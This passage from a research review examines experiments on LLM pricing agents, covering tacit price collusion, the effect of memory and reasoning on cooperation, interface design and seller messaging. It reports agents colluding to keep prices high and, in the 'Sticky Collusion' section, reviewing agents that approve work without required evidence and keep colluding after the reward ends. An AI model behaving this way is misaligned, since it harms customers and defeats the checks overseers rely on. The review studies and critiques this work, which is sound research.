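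Each session received a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The average was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the ban and 1.82 with penalties. The penalties lowered the score for all six pairings. The ban lowered it for Grok-4 Fast, from 3.20 to 2.40, but raised it for GPT-5 Mini, from 2.93 to 3.60. Mixed pairs scored much like matched ones.

Agents clearly responded to the fines, but the score can't show that customers benefited. The score combines how far each firm specialises with how concentrated each product's supply is, and the program penalised both. The harmless 80–5 outcome would score 4. Profits also fell, but the fines were deducted from them.

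Enforcement may not work as uniformly in price competition. *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026) compared three interventions in a pricing duopoly: recording prices without interfering, asking for one revision, and vetoing a price. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive price. Asking for a revision worked best for DeepSeek-Chat V3 and pushed prices below the competitive level, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above that level under all three interventions. The models also treated the price cap differently in their private notes. GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it, whereas Claude described the lower price as its own discovery about the market. A regulator who tested only one model could easily choose the wrong intervention for another.

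### When both sellers ask the same model

Each change discussed so far moved prices by some amount. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) describe a market that could instead switch from one state to another. Their argument is mathematical, and nobody has yet tested it in an experiment.

Two sellers ask the same language model whether to charge a high or a low price. If both charge the high price, each earns 2r, where r is a number between 1 and 2. If both charge the low price, each earns 2. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 2 + r and the other earns r. With r = 1.5, these profits are 3, 2, 3.5 and 1.5, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

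In each round, the model is in a high-price or low-price mode, which is the same for both sellers. Each seller separately receives advice that matches the mode with probability f, which Cao and Hu call output fidelity. The provider periodically retrains the model on both sellers' results. If high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, the high-price mode becomes more common. Otherwise, it becomes less common.

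When f is large, a seller with high-price advice usually has a rival who got the same advice. The records then show high prices earning about 3 and low prices about 2, and retraining favours the high price. Either seller could still have earned 0.5 more by going low, whatever the other did, but a comparison of averages hides this. When f is small, the sellers often receive different advice, and the low price looks better. The dividing line is

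f = (1 + √((2 − r)/r))/2,

which is 0.79 for r = 1.5. At f = 0.78, the high-price mode dies out wherever it starts, and only stray outputs, 22 percent of the advice, recommend the high price. At f = 0.80, a model that begins in the high-price mode more than a third of the time moves towards using it two thirds of the time, and 60 percent of its advice is then to price high. A model that begins below a third still ends up competitive. Firms tend to turn down the randomness of a model's output so that its decisions are reproducible, and in this theory that caution pushes f over the line.

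The result assumes that both sellers use the same model and generally follow its advice (ignoring the advice at random has the same effect as lowering f), and that the provider retrains on both sellers' profits. The most important assumption is that the model uses the same mode for both sellers in each round. If it chose a mode separately for each seller, their advice would no longer be linked, the low price would always earn more on average, and retraining would lead to competition at any f. Cao and Hu justify the link by citing the preferences a model acquires in training, but a stable preference is different from a mode that varies from round to round and is always the same for both sellers. That variation would probably have to come from outside the model, for example from news that reaches both sellers' prompts.

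Sellers in this model neither retaliate against price cuts nor remember them, so the high prices are not tacit collusion in the usual sense. The paper's current title, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, no longer includes the word "collusion". Lin and colleagues varied the randomness of GPT-4.1's output and found market division at all three settings, but their models did not learn from the sellers' profits between rounds. A proper test would require retraining a shared model on those profits and repeating this at several levels of randomness above and below the predicted threshold.

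## What happens when agents remember more, or reflect before acting?

Sellers in Cao and Hu's model keep no record of past prices, so they can't punish a price cut. Retaliation can explain collusion or cooperation only if agents keep such a record. Without one, each round is a separate game in which defection earns the most.

In theory, though, players need very little memory to sustain cooperation. Suppose each player cooperates if everyone cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. This rule requires remembering only one round, and a single defection ends cooperation for good, just as under a grim trigger. A player who sees 80 rounds can follow the same rule by ignoring all but the latest. More memory therefore can't rule cooperation out, but players won't necessarily choose to cooperate.

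When players sometimes make mistakes, a longer record could help them tell an isolated mistake from a habit, or it could keep reminding them of an old one. *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews mathematical models that differ on which effect is larger. Longer memory stabilises cooperation in some models and traps players in cycles of punishment in others, while in some an intermediate length works best. In experiments with people, Ma and colleagues (2021) found that a limited record supported more cooperation than a long one.

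### From no memory to 80 rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues measured the effect in seven open-weight language models. Each model played against copies of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the Traveler's Dilemma and a version of the Trust Game. In this version of the Trust Game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. One player can get 20 by defecting against a cooperator. The other would get only 6, so it has reason to defect only if it expects the first player to defect.

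Before each decision, the agents saw the results of the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and wrote out their reasoning. The researchers ran every combination three times, for up to 500 rounds. The grim-trigger condition requires the chance of another round to be at least 25 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma, 50 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and 63 percent for the tempted player in the Trust Game. The prompt gave the chance as 99 percent, so full cooperation is theoretically possible in all four games at every history length except zero.

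The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices for six of the 28 pairings of model and game.

| Model and game | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, Prisoner's Dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Trust Game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Trust Game | 0.2 | 100.0 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 2.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
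| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, Traveler's Dilemma | 35.2 | 0.4 | 99.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 |

Cooperation fell with longer history in 18 of the 28 model-game pairings. As history grew from 2 to 80 rounds, the fall ranged from 3 percentage points (Mistral-7B in the Trust Game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game), with a median of 39.

The paper calls the other ten pairings of model and game immune because cooperation stayed at 95 percent or more. This is true only at memory lengths of 2 or more, and even there Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dips to 90.2 percent in the Trust Game. Five of the ten pairings come from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents cooperated in practically every round, so even a long memory contained almost no defection. Immunity also depends on the game as well as the model, since Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating in three games but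 its cooperation collapsed in the fourth.

Runs of the same configuration sometimes differed widely when memory was longer. For Llama-4-Scout-17B in the public goods game, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.2 points at length 2 to 24.0 at length 80. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2 percent cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma at length 40, with a standard deviation of 46.6, as would happen if one run cooperated almost always and the other two almost never, leaving the average far from all three. The paper presents growing variance as a general pattern, but the spread grew in ten of the 18 pairings where cooperation declined. It shrank in the other eight, mostly where cooperation had fallen close to zero.

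Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to how long a defection stays visible. An agent occasionally defects, if only because its answers are partly random, and its partner retaliates. With a two-round window, both events soon disappear and the agents can start afresh, whereas an 80-round window keeps them in the prompt while further retaliation accumulates.

### How one study can report either sign

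In the Trust Game, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation rate was 3.4 percent with no memory, 99.3 percent with three rounds of memory and 7.3 percent with 80 rounds. Whether memory appears to raise or lower cooperation therefore depends on which history lengths a study compares. A study that tested only one length would miss the effect and might report that the model almost always cooperates or almost always defects.

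The length of the game also matters. In round ten, an agent that may look back 80 rounds sees no more than one that may look back ten, so a ten-round game like the one Ye and colleagues use can't show the effects of long memory. Cooperation also takes time to break down. In the Trust Game at length 80, Gemma-3-12B earned 5.19 points per round when all rounds counted equally, but 6.32 when each round counted 1 percent less than the one before. It therefore earned more in the early rounds, and a researcher who stopped there would have seen a milder decline.

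The meaning of "no memory" varies between studies. Hishiki and colleagues had 100 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash move around a two-dimensional space and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours. Cooperation was 90 percent with no memory, 26 percent with one remembered encounter per neighbour and 8 percent with three. Liu and colleagues found that the first remembered round usually raises cooperation sharply. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because Hishiki's agents could always see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating, so even those without memory had roughly the information that Liu's agents had with one remembered round.

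Those agents also had randomly drawn personality scores. When Hishiki and colleagues removed the scores from the prompt, remembering one encounter lowered cooperation only from 96 to 83 percent. They suggest that agents with distrustful personalities start the defections that memory then preserves. These results come from one model, because the researchers have withdrawn their results for a second, Gemma 3, until they can validate them.

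Whether a longer memory raises or lowers cooperation can also depend on how the model was trained. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of seven models: the base model, trained only to predict text, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. The agents played for 200 rounds and saw either the last two rounds or the last 40. Averaged over six games, the longer window lowered cooperation by 1 point in the base models, 8 points after training on examples and 11 points after the further training, though it raised cooperation in five of the seven base models. These declines are smaller than in *The Memory Curse*, where the same change from two rounds to 40 lowered cooperation by an average of 24 points across the 28 pairings.

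### Testing the explanation

A longer history changes both the length of the prompt and the events in it. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all but the last two with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation in the Trust Game rose from 6.9 to 97.4 percent for Llama-3.3-70B and from 9.5 to 84.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B, with smaller gains for GPT-OSS-20B (3.4 to 36.3 percent) and Mistral-7B (34.8 to 45.4 percent). A long prompt alone therefore doesn't cause the collapse in cooperation. All five models tested also cooperated more than they had with a genuine two-round history, which suggests that long memory strengthens whatever pattern it contains.

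That isn't necessarily a flaw. An agent that reads of 78 rounds of mutual cooperation has good reason to trust its partner, since it can't know that the records are false. The test doesn't show that agents give past defections too much weight, as the word "curse" implies. In a variant for the Traveler's Dilemma, the invented rounds mixed full cooperation with full defection. GPT-OSS-20B then cooperated only 3.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent when the invented rounds were all cooperative. Gemma-3-12B still cooperated 94.5 percent of the time, compared with 35.3 percent with its real history. The variant changed claims of 4 to the fully cooperative 5, which may have made the record look more cooperative than the original.

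The researchers next had agents give only their decision, without written reasoning. With a history of 80 rounds, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game rose from 6.9 to 100 percent. The paper highlights the game with the largest change for each model, so these highlighted results overstate the typical effect. Across all 28 pairings of model and game at that history length, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four and equal in seven. Extending the history from two rounds to 80 lowered average cooperation by 27 percentage points with written reasoning and by 15 without it.

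Written reasoning thus seems to account for part of the decline. Without it, the two GPT-OSS models' cooperation still fell steeply in most games, perhaps because they are trained to reason before answering regardless of the prompt. Other models may have fallen back on a fixed answer. At length 80, Gemma-3-12B always cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma and never in the public goods game, so it was insensitive to memory but not generally cooperative.

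The no-reasoning results at length 3 look suspect. Gemma contributed 79 percent of the time in the public goods game at that length, but never at lengths 2 or 5. Llama-4-Scout-17B cooperated 99 percent of the time in the Traveler's Dilemma at length 3 and less than 1 percent at the neighbouring lengths. Both length-3 rates are close to those from the runs with written reasoning, so someone may have mixed up the prompts. Such a mix-up would not affect the comparison between lengths 2 and 80.

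Reasoning also lowers cooperation when agents have no history to remember. In Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma with no visible history, cooperation averaged 97 percent without written reasoning and 43 percent with it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reports that in a single-round public goods game, OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered directly and far less when it reasoned step by step. Defection earns a higher payoff in a single-round game, so the models may be working out the game correctly. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason often struggled to sustain cooperation even in a public goods game where players could enforce norms, while ordinary models cooperated about as well as people do.

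Liu and colleagues paired agents that had a two-round memory window with agents that had an 80-round window, to see whose behaviour changes with memory. In the Trust Game, the long-memory agent cooperated 10 to 28 points less than its partner, although both played the same rounds. But the short-memory agent always had the first seat, and the two seats have different payoffs, which may explain some of the gap.

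The public goods game avoids this problem because all players have the same role. When one short-memory copy of GPT-OSS-20B played with two long-memory copies, it contributed 38 percent of the time and they contributed 5 percent. Llama-4-Scout-17B had almost no such gap, and its mixed groups cooperated more than groups with only short memories, which contradicts the paper's claim that distrust spreads from a single long-memory member. The averages are also unstable. For groups of three long-memory GPT-OSS-20B agents, the paper reports a rate of 5.2 percent in its main results and 21.2 percent in this test.

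A count of terms in the agents' written reasoning at length 80 led to the last intervention. Terms about the future made up half of the matched terms in the immune pairings and a third in the declining ones, and the rest were about risk and past patterns. The future terms include phrases about mutual and continued cooperation, which an agent would use when it is about to cooperate, so the count alone can't establish a cause. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning from the public goods game, selected for their forward-looking style.

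At length 80, the trained model's cooperation rose from 50 to almost 100 percent in the public goods game, from 35 to 100 percent in the Trust Game, from 85 to 100 percent in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 17 to 96 percent in the Traveler's Dilemma. The Traveler's Dilemma result is the best evidence that the model did more than copy an answer, because A0 was the label for the cooperative choice in the training examples but is the lowest and least cooperative claim in that game.

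Still, the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead. The researchers didn't select examples by the action chosen, but 98 percent of the reasoning that passed their style filter ended in cooperation. Training another copy on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking language would show which it had learned. Pairing the model with a partner that always defects would too, because an agent that thinks ahead should eventually stop cooperating, while one that has only learned to cooperate would continue.

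An experiment in *Coopshift* suggests that some of the response to history isn't strategic. Models made a single decision in a public goods game, with records from earlier games either shown or hidden. In some cases, the prompt said this was the final round. Keeping the money then pays more regardless of what happened before, so an agent interested only in its payoff would ignore the records. Showing them still lowered contributions by 16 points in models trained on examples and by 12 in those with further training, although the effect varied widely between models.

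### Notes and second thoughts

The agents in *The Memory Curse* had only the raw history. In many pricing experiments, agents also keep notes of their plans and insights, which they rewrite every round. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which adapts the prompts of Fish and colleagues, the plans include whether to match or undercut the rival.

When agents write notes to themselves, the nominal history length understates how far back their memory reaches. In Lee's markets, agents see a table of the last 20 periods plus two notes, a plan and an insight, of at most 40 words each. The table is a factual record that loses its oldest row as each new one arrives, while the notes contain the agent's own interpretation and can last as long as the agent keeps copying them. A conclusion drawn in period 5 can therefore still affect the price in period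 200, and a mistaken one can outlast the evidence that would have corrected it.

It is unclear whether the memory curse would carry over to pricing. If it did, longer histories would lead to lower prices, because high prices are the cooperative outcome for sellers. The main experiments of Lee, Tran and Yu, and Fish and colleagues use history windows of 20, 30 and 100 periods, but they differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show the effect of memory alone. Whether the software presents the market history as a full record or a summary may matter as much as the history's length.

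"Reflection" can mean keeping notes or reconsidering a decision before acting, and these can have opposite effects. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*, asking GPT-4o to reconsider its choice reduced cooperation by 57.7 percent. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents choose whether to pay to benefit someone else and can pass on gossip about one another. Removing their reflective notes made Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct stop cooperating entirely, while DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode and o4-mini still cooperated almost always.

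The paper concludes that weaker reasoners need the notes, but reasoning ability can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini, a small and older model, stayed above 90 percent without them. The gossip also remained available and may have substituted for memory.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Memory can also preserve cooperation that an operator wants to stop. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies pairs of agents that check each other's work. The reward led them to approve work without the evidence their rules required. Once this had become a pattern, Cahyono saved each pair's history and resumed from it several times, making a different change each time. Because every run started from the same history, differences between the runs can't come from how the collusion began.

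In all three models tested, most of the collusion continued after the reward stopped, usually even when the agents were notified that it had ended. Deleting both agents' memories stopped the collusion in every case, but deleting only their private reflections made little difference.

In a small trial with one model, agents that could see only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of view, while agents that could see the full history continued. A long record sustained cooperation in this trial but usually undermined it in *The Memory Curse*. The results are compatible if memory reinforces whatever behavior is already established, as the experiment with invented records also suggests.

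The main results come from pairs that had already colluded while checking computer code. Cahyono also ran a small pilot with one model on database searches. In the pilot, collusion again continued when the reward stopped without notice, but it nearly ended when the agents were told that the reward had stopped. In both kinds of task, the agents could approve work only by breaking the rule, so breaking it was partly a sensible adaptation, though less so once the reward had stopped. A trial in the pricing duopoly was not a usable test of persistence, because agents without any memory opened above the monopoly price. Clearing both sellers' memories in that trial ended the established pattern but raised prices instead of restoring competition.

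## Does it matter how the agent sees the market and submits its decisions?

In an experiment by Bichler and colleagues, showing pricing agents only the last five periods instead of the last 100 did not lower their prices. Giving them a summary of the 100 periods almost halved the amount by which their prices exceeded the competitive price. The format of the history is one part of the interface, the way the software presents the market to a model and turns its answers into prices.

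### Two ways to connect a model to a market

Bichler and colleagues label each interface with a three-part code. The first letter is P if the model names a single price (a point) and D if it gives a probability distribution over prices. The second letter is R if the model sees a raw record of past periods and S if it sees a summary. The third part is the number of periods between calls to the model. The code leaves out the prompt and whether the agent sees its rival's price.

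P-R-1 closely follows the set-up of Fish and colleagues but uses Gemini 3 Flash instead of GPT-4. In every period, the model receives the P1 instructions, its own notes and a raw record of the last 100 periods, including the rival's prices. It then submits one price.

With D-S-25, the software calls the model once every 25 periods and gives it a table summarizing the last 75 periods, with one row for each price the agent charged. Each row shows how many times the agent used that price, the average sales and profit, the latest profit and the trend. The model also sees its notes and its previous distribution, but not the rival's prices. It replies with a probability for each of 21 allowed prices, and the software draws a price from these probabilities in each of the next 25 periods. A run of 2,000 periods therefore needs 80 calls per firm instead of 2,000, which makes this interface much cheaper.

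D-S-25 also replaces P1 with a neutral prompt that asks for prices that perform well. A third interface, D-S-50, resembles D-S-25 but uses P1, with a decision every 50 periods.

### The same market, different prices

The researchers first had each interface compete against a copy of itself in the winner-takes-all market, where production costs 0.10 and customers pay at most 0.36. With P-R-1, customers paid 0.322 on average near the end of the runs, and the firms kept 85 percent of the gains from trade. With D-S-25 and D-S-50, customers paid 0.113, one price step above cost, and the firms kept 5 percent. The P-R-1 result comes from five runs of 300 periods and the others from ten runs of 2,000 periods each.

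The prompt can't explain this contrast, because D-S-50 used the same profit-oriented text as P-R-1. The longer runs probably don't explain it either, since D-S prices fell early.

For D-S-25, though, the competitive result is partly due to selection. The researchers chose D-S-25 from ten configurations they had tested in this same market, using a rule that favoured play close to equilibrium. They chose D-S-50 for high profits and prices, after excluding the configurations that scored worst on the first rule's criteria, so it is more informative that D-S-50 also ended one step above cost.

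### Changing one component at a time

To find out which component matters, Bichler and colleagues moved to the standard duopoly and ran ablations, changing parts of the system to see what each contributes. They started from P-R-1 and kept Gemini 3 Flash and P1 throughout. They ran each configuration five times, with 300 decisions per firm in each run, and calculated the index over the last 100 periods.

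| Output | History | Rival's price | Periods per decision | Average price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any single price (starting point) | Raw, 100 periods | Visible | 1 | 0.97 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw, 100 | Visible | 1 | 1.09 |
| Distribution over 21 prices | Raw, 100 | Visible | 1 | 1.07 |
| Any single price | Raw, 100 | Hidden | 1 | 0.56 |
| Any single price | Summary, 100 | Visible | 1 | 0.53 |
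| Any single price | Summary, 100 | Hidden | 1 | 0.31 |
| One of 21 prices | Summary, 100 | Hidden | 1 | 0.34 |
| Distribution over 21 prices | Summary, 100 | Hidden | 1 | 0.24 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw, 5 | Visible | 1 | 1.13 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw, 250 | Visible | 50 | 1.00 |
| Distribution over 21 prices | Raw, 250 | Visible | 50 | 1.04 |
| Distribution over 21 prices | Summary, 250 | Hidden | 50 | 0.14 |

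A thirteenth configuration put P-R-1 in the winner-takes-all market, where it scored 0.88 on that market's own scale.

The output format made little difference. Agents that could see raw histories and rival prices stayed near the monopoly price whether they named any price, picked from a list or gave probabilities. The values above 1 partly reflect a change of scale, because the researchers recalculated both benchmarks for agents limited to 21 prices. On the usual scale, the 1.09 would be about 1.05. The paper's main text reports the last row as 0.13, using the usual scale and a longer scoring window.

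Summarising the history and hiding the rival's price each cut the index by more than two fifths, but the effect of hiding the price was much less predictable. The five runs of the starting configuration scored between 0.92 and 1.01. All five runs with a summary scored below 0.92, which would have a 1 in 252 chance of happening if the summary had no effect. With the rival's price hidden, the runs scored between about 0.25 and 0.93. The researchers call a change robust only if every run scores below the starting configuration's range, so hiding the price fails their test because one run scored 0.01 too high. All four configurations with both changes pass.

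The effects of the two changes overlap. Adding their separate effects would predict an index of 0.12 for the combination, but the measured index was 0.31. Hiding the rival's price lowered the index by 0.41 when agents had the raw record and by 0.22 when they had a summary, so its measured effect depends on the starting configuration.

With all the changes together, the average price fell from 1.91 to 1.53, and customers' surplus (the value they get beyond what they pay) rose from 47 to 92 percent of its level under competition.

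### Why the information might matter

In theory, hiding rivals' prices from agents lowers prices because it makes retaliation harder. In this market, though, an agent with a raw record could still work out its rival's price from its own sales. Some pairs may have done so and others not, which would help explain the wide spread between runs.

The summary has a subtler effect. In the version with visible prices, it still includes the rival's average price but loses the order of events. Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and earn 33.7 per 100 customers. One cuts its price to 1.66 and earns 41, until the rival follows and both earn 29. If the first seller then goes back to 1.93 alone, it earns 20. A raw record lets the agent see that its own cut came before the rival's. A table sorted by price shows only that the latest profit was 20 at the high price and 29 at the low one, so the high price looks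 worse.

D-S-25 agents seem to search their own results in this way. Bichler and colleagues could imitate them with a simple rule that never considers how the rival will react. The rule keeps much of the recent pricing pattern, favours prices that have lately earned well, penalises prices above the one used most, and tries a few higher prices. When the rule replaced the agent in 70 games, its final price differed from the agent's by 0.020 on average, or one and a half price steps. Six alternative rules did worse. Bichler and colleagues added the tendency to keep the recent pattern after an earlier version undercut rivals too much.

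The agents' notes also changed with the interface. The researchers searched them for phrases about the rival, such as mentions of its likely reaction, a price war or undercutting. At least one such phrase appeared in 96 to 99 percent of notes with raw histories and visible prices, compared with 3 to 6 percent with summaries and hidden prices. The search measures only wording, though 58 of the 66 matches the researchers checked by hand were correct.

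They conclude that the information an agent receives determines whether it reasons about its rival or about its own results. Some of this effect is unavoidable, because an agent that never sees its rival's price has little to write about the rival. How often agents mention the rival also isn't closely related to how high they price. When only the history was summarised, 82 percent of notes discussed the rival, compared with 45 percent when only the rival's price was hidden, yet the price index was almost the same. The notes don't reliably predict behaviour either. Tran and Yu found that most agents that write about price wars never start one.

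Another possibility is that raw histories make agents stop experimenting. In the starting configuration, agents repeated their previous price in 92 percent of their last 50 decisions. With both a summary and hidden rival prices, agents that could name any price repeated their previous one 55 percent of the time. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) found that pre-processing the history, such as by summarising it, was crucial for getting models to explore. Agents with raw histories might therefore stay at a high price even if they don't expect retaliation. This can't be the whole explanation, because agents with raw histories but hidden rival prices tried more different prices than agents in any other configuration.

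### When the rival has a different interface

An interface that leads to low prices when an agent competes with a copy of itself may not do so against another kind of agent. In the winner-takes-all market, Bichler and colleagues paired P-R-1 with D-S-1, which reads a summary and submits a distribution every period.

When both agents could see prices, they reached the top of the price range after about 45 periods. In the last 100 periods, P-R-1 always charged the maximum of 0.36, even after D-S-1 undercut it. D-S-1 charged the same price two thirds of the time and one step less otherwise. At equal prices, each firm earned 130 per period, but when D-S-1 charged less, it earned 247 and P-R-1 earned nothing. D-S-1 therefore took 66 percent of the profit.

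When the researchers hid the rival's price from D-S-1, the average price that customers paid fell from 0.356 to 0.26, still far above the competitive range of 0.10 to 0.126. D-S-1's own sales showed that high prices were profitable, and it raised its price after P-R-1 did, while usually charging less. P-R-1 occasionally cut its price to win back customers, then returned to a high one. The researchers call this cycle "anchor-and-harvest", where the anchor is one seller's high price. D-S-1 earned 71 percent of the profit despite having less information.

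Each of these results comes from a single run. Lee found a similar division of profit with 20 runs per combination, but the agents in that study differed in model, not interface. Gemini tended to settle at a higher price than Claude or DeepSeek, but when paired with either one, Gemini earned less.

But the seller that holds the high price doesn't always lose out. Bichler and colleagues paired P-R-1 with P-S-1, which differs only in having a summarised history. P-S-1 took 86 percent of the profit when both agents saw prices, but when P-S-1 could not see its rival's price, P-R-1 undercut it and took 75 percent. Adding a second D-S-1 agent to the market with P-R-1 brought prices down to the competitive range or just above it, while four P-R-1 agents settled at the maximum price. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

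P-R-1 doesn't keep prices high against every opponent either. In the standard duopoly, its price index averaged about 1 against a copy of itself and 0.36 against Exp3, a learning algorithm that uses only its own profits. It averaged 0.04 against an algorithm that uses the rival's price to calculate what every other price would have earned. Each average comes from three to five runs. The model also matters. With raw histories, visible prices and the P1 instructions, Garra's DeepSeek-V3.1 agents set lower prices than GPT-4 had.

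A firm might still choose the interface with lower prices. In the winner-takes-all market, over ten runs against each of four learning algorithms, D-S-25 took 71 to 72 percent of the profit, mainly by undercutting the algorithms while they were still exploring.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that online marketplaces could give pricing agents delayed or summarised data instead of rivals' raw prices. This might be less effective if some sellers could still get the full price record elsewhere, judging by the run in which only D-S-1 lacked price data.

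### The missing combinations

The ablations varied three output formats, two kinds of history, the visibility of the rival's price and two decision intervals, which make 24 combinations. The researchers ran 11 of them, not counting the five-period history and the other market. For example, they never tested a distribution with a summary and visible prices. Running all 24 combinations five times would have taken 120 runs instead of 65, although the researchers are right that testing every possible interface is infeasible. The 120 runs would have required about 72,000 model calls, fewer than half of the 176,000 that Lee made with cheaper models.

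Some of the components also combine several changes. The summary removes the order of events, merges periods and adds calculated statistics, so its effect could come from any of these. Giving agents the raw record together with the same statistics would help separate these effects. The longer decision interval came with a longer history, and it leaves only two decisions per firm in the last 100 periods. All but one of the ablations used the standard duopoly, so they don't directly show which component explains the difference between P-R-1 and D-S-25 in the winner-takes-all market.

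*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tests every combination of a smaller set of choices about how to show agents the game's history. In the game, 18 GPT-4o agents chose routes through a road network for 40 rounds, with costs that rose as more drivers used a road. The history was either a running conversation or a table of past rounds, covered either everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and reported either payoffs or regret (how much more the best route would have earned). In one version of the game, one route was always at least as good as the others for each driver, so in equilibrium all 18 take it, even though all of them would be better off splitting evenly between the other two.

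Hiding the other drivers' choices moved play towards equilibrium in all four comparisons, as hiding prices did in the duopoly, but the size of the effect varied greatly:

| History format | Feedback | Drivers on the equilibrium route, all choices shown | Only own choices shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Payoff | 4.7 | 8.3 |
| Conversation | Regret | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Table | Payoff | 10.9 | 15.9 |
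| Table | Regret | 17.4 | 17.7 |

A study that changed one component at a time would have found an effect of nearly eight drivers if it started from a conversation with regret, but almost no effect if it started from a table with regret.

The table format also brought play closer to equilibrium, but this is weaker support for the pricing result on summaries because the table, which Goodyear and colleagues call a summary, lists every round in order, much like the raw record in P-R-1. In a second version of the game, an even split between two routes was both the equilibrium and the best outcome for the group. Agents with the conversation format crowded onto one route and earned less, so the departure from equilibrium here was poor play, not cooperation.

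## Does letting agents exchange messages produce collusion and cooperation?

In most of the experiments discussed so far, agents could learn about each other only from prices, sales and past choices. Letting agents exchange messages usually raises cooperation in public goods games and similar dilemmas, often by a lot. In markets, sellers with a message channel readily propose high prices to each other, but the evidence that prices then rise is weaker. In the most detailed experiment, the sellers did not become richer.

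Studies use "collusion" to mean what agents say to each other, what they then do, or the harm that others suffer. Any of these can occur without the others, so studies need to measure each separately.

### What a message can change

Agents can use messages to state what they intend to do, propose a price for everyone to charge, promise to keep to it, threaten anyone who does not, or pass on information such as a buyer's latest bid. In nearly all these experiments, messages are free to send and not binding, which game theorists call cheap talk.

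In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cheap talk should have no effect. A player scores more by defecting, regardless of what the other has promised. A promise to cooperate also carries no information, because a player who plans to defect gains if the other believes it, and so would make the same promise as a player who plans to cooperate.

Messages can affect play when a game has more than one stable outcome. In a Stag Hunt, players do best if they all hunt a stag, but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing, which is worse than catching a hare. A player who says "stag" and expects the others to believe it will want to hunt stag, so the others have good reason to believe it. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes a pilot study in which four agents could each send one word. Cooperation rose from 0 to 96.7 percent in groups of four different models, and from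 52.2 to 100 percent in groups made up of two same-family pairs.

Repeated dilemmas also have many stable outcomes. In the standard pricing duopoly, two patient sellers could sustain any price from 1.47 to 1.93 if each expected a price cut to lead to permanent competition. A message proposing 1.80 can settle which of these prices they aim for, but only the expected retaliation keeps them there. In laboratory experiments with people, credible threats to punish cheating help collusion more than other messages do.

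Communication also matters legally because high prices alone may not violate competition law, so authorities look mainly for evidence of communication, as Cooper and Kuhn note. Cartels keep communicating despite large fines, which suggests that they find it valuable, but economists do not fully understand why.

A message to a language model is also text in its prompt. If one seller writes that everyone should ask $95, the number 95 appears in the other sellers' prompts, and those sellers may move their asking prices towards it without having agreed to anything.

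### Sellers with and without a chat channel

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions of their double auction with a message channel between sellers and ten without. GPT-4.1 played all the buyers and sellers. With the channel on, sellers read each other's latest messages before setting their next ask.

The researchers recorded the sellers' asking prices, how much these differed, the prices of completed trades and the sellers' total profit. They also used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to grade the sellers' private reasoning for coordination. The researchers withheld the sellers' messages from it so that its score would reflect intent and not just explicit agreements. When the judge graded 500 rounds ten times each, its scores were almost identical (an agreement of 0.95, where 1 is perfect). This shows that the judge was consistent, but doesn't test whether its scores were correct.

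Sellers who could message each other had clearly higher coordination scores. Their average ask stayed above the $90 benchmark, and their asks became more alike over the session. Sellers who couldn't message each other still showed some signs of coordination in their reasoning, but after the first ten rounds they no longer asked for more than $90.

The effect on actual trades was smaller. The table shows the results of all the study's experiments. The last column gives the estimated number of lots the sellers sold, which is their profit divided by the average margin over their $80 valuation. The maximum was 150.

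| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Channel, oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Channel, urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Channel, oversight and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| Channel, GPT-4.1 sellers, buyers of both models | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Channel, mixed sellers, buyers of both models | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
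| Channel, Claude-3.7-Sonnet sellers, buyers of both models | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |

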